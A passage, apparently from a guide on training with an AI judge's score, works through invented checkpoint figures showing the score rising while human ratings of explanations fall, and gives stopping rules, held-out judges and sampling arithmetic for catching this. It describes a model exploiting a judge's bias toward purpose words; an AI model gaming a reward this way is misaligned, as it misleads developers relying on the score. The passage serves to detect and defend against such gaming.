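Suppose the developers follow this procedure for one weight and get the results below, which are invented. People rated 300 explanations from each run at each checkpoint. The developers fitted both calibration lines to the ratings from the first checkpoint, so the scores match the human average there.

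| Checkpoint | Training score | Held-out score | Human average | Human average without the score | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | −0.9 |

Between the first two checkpoints, the score rose by 0.4 and the human average by 0.2, so about half of the predicted improvement was real. Between the second and third, the score rose by another 0.4 while the human average fell by 0.3. People now rated the explanations no higher than those from the comparison run, so using the score no longer had any benefit. The stopping rule ended the run at this point, and the developers went back to the second checkpoint.

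If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error is 0.07 for each human average and 0.10 for the difference between two averages. The 95% interval is 0.01 to 0.39 for the rise of 0.2 and −0.49 to −0.11 for the change of −0.3. With only 100 explanations per checkpoint, the second interval would run from −0.63 to 0.03, so the developers could not be confident that quality had fallen.

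The held-out score stopped rising at the third checkpoint, which is a useful warning. It did not fall, probably because the second judge shares some of the first judge's bias toward purpose words. Developers can use a held-out score to decide when to collect human ratings early, but not as a replacement for those ratings.

Three weights and a comparison run, each with three checkpoints, require ratings of 3,600 explanations, or 10,800 ratings with three raters per explanation. Using one rater per explanation would cut the number of ratings by two thirds and raise the standard error of each average only from 0.07 to 0.09, if the raters' errors are independent. The developers can also stop collecting ratings for a weight once its run has ended.

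Choosing the best of several checkpoints makes its average look slightly too good. If three checkpoints were equally good, the highest of their averages would exceed the true value by about 0.06 points. The developers should therefore have people rate a new sample from the second checkpoint before releasing it. If they want to keep using the score, they should also fit a new calibration line to those ratings. In another training run, they could set a target near 5.2 on the current calibration and place more checkpoints around it, since quality may have peaked anywhere between the first checkpoint and the third.

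Human ratings of how clearly an explanation states a purpose can also rise while the stated purposes become less accurate. If accuracy matters, the developers should have raters judge it separately at each checkpoint. The stopping rule should apply to each rating separately, so that a rise in clarity can't make up for a fall in accuracy.
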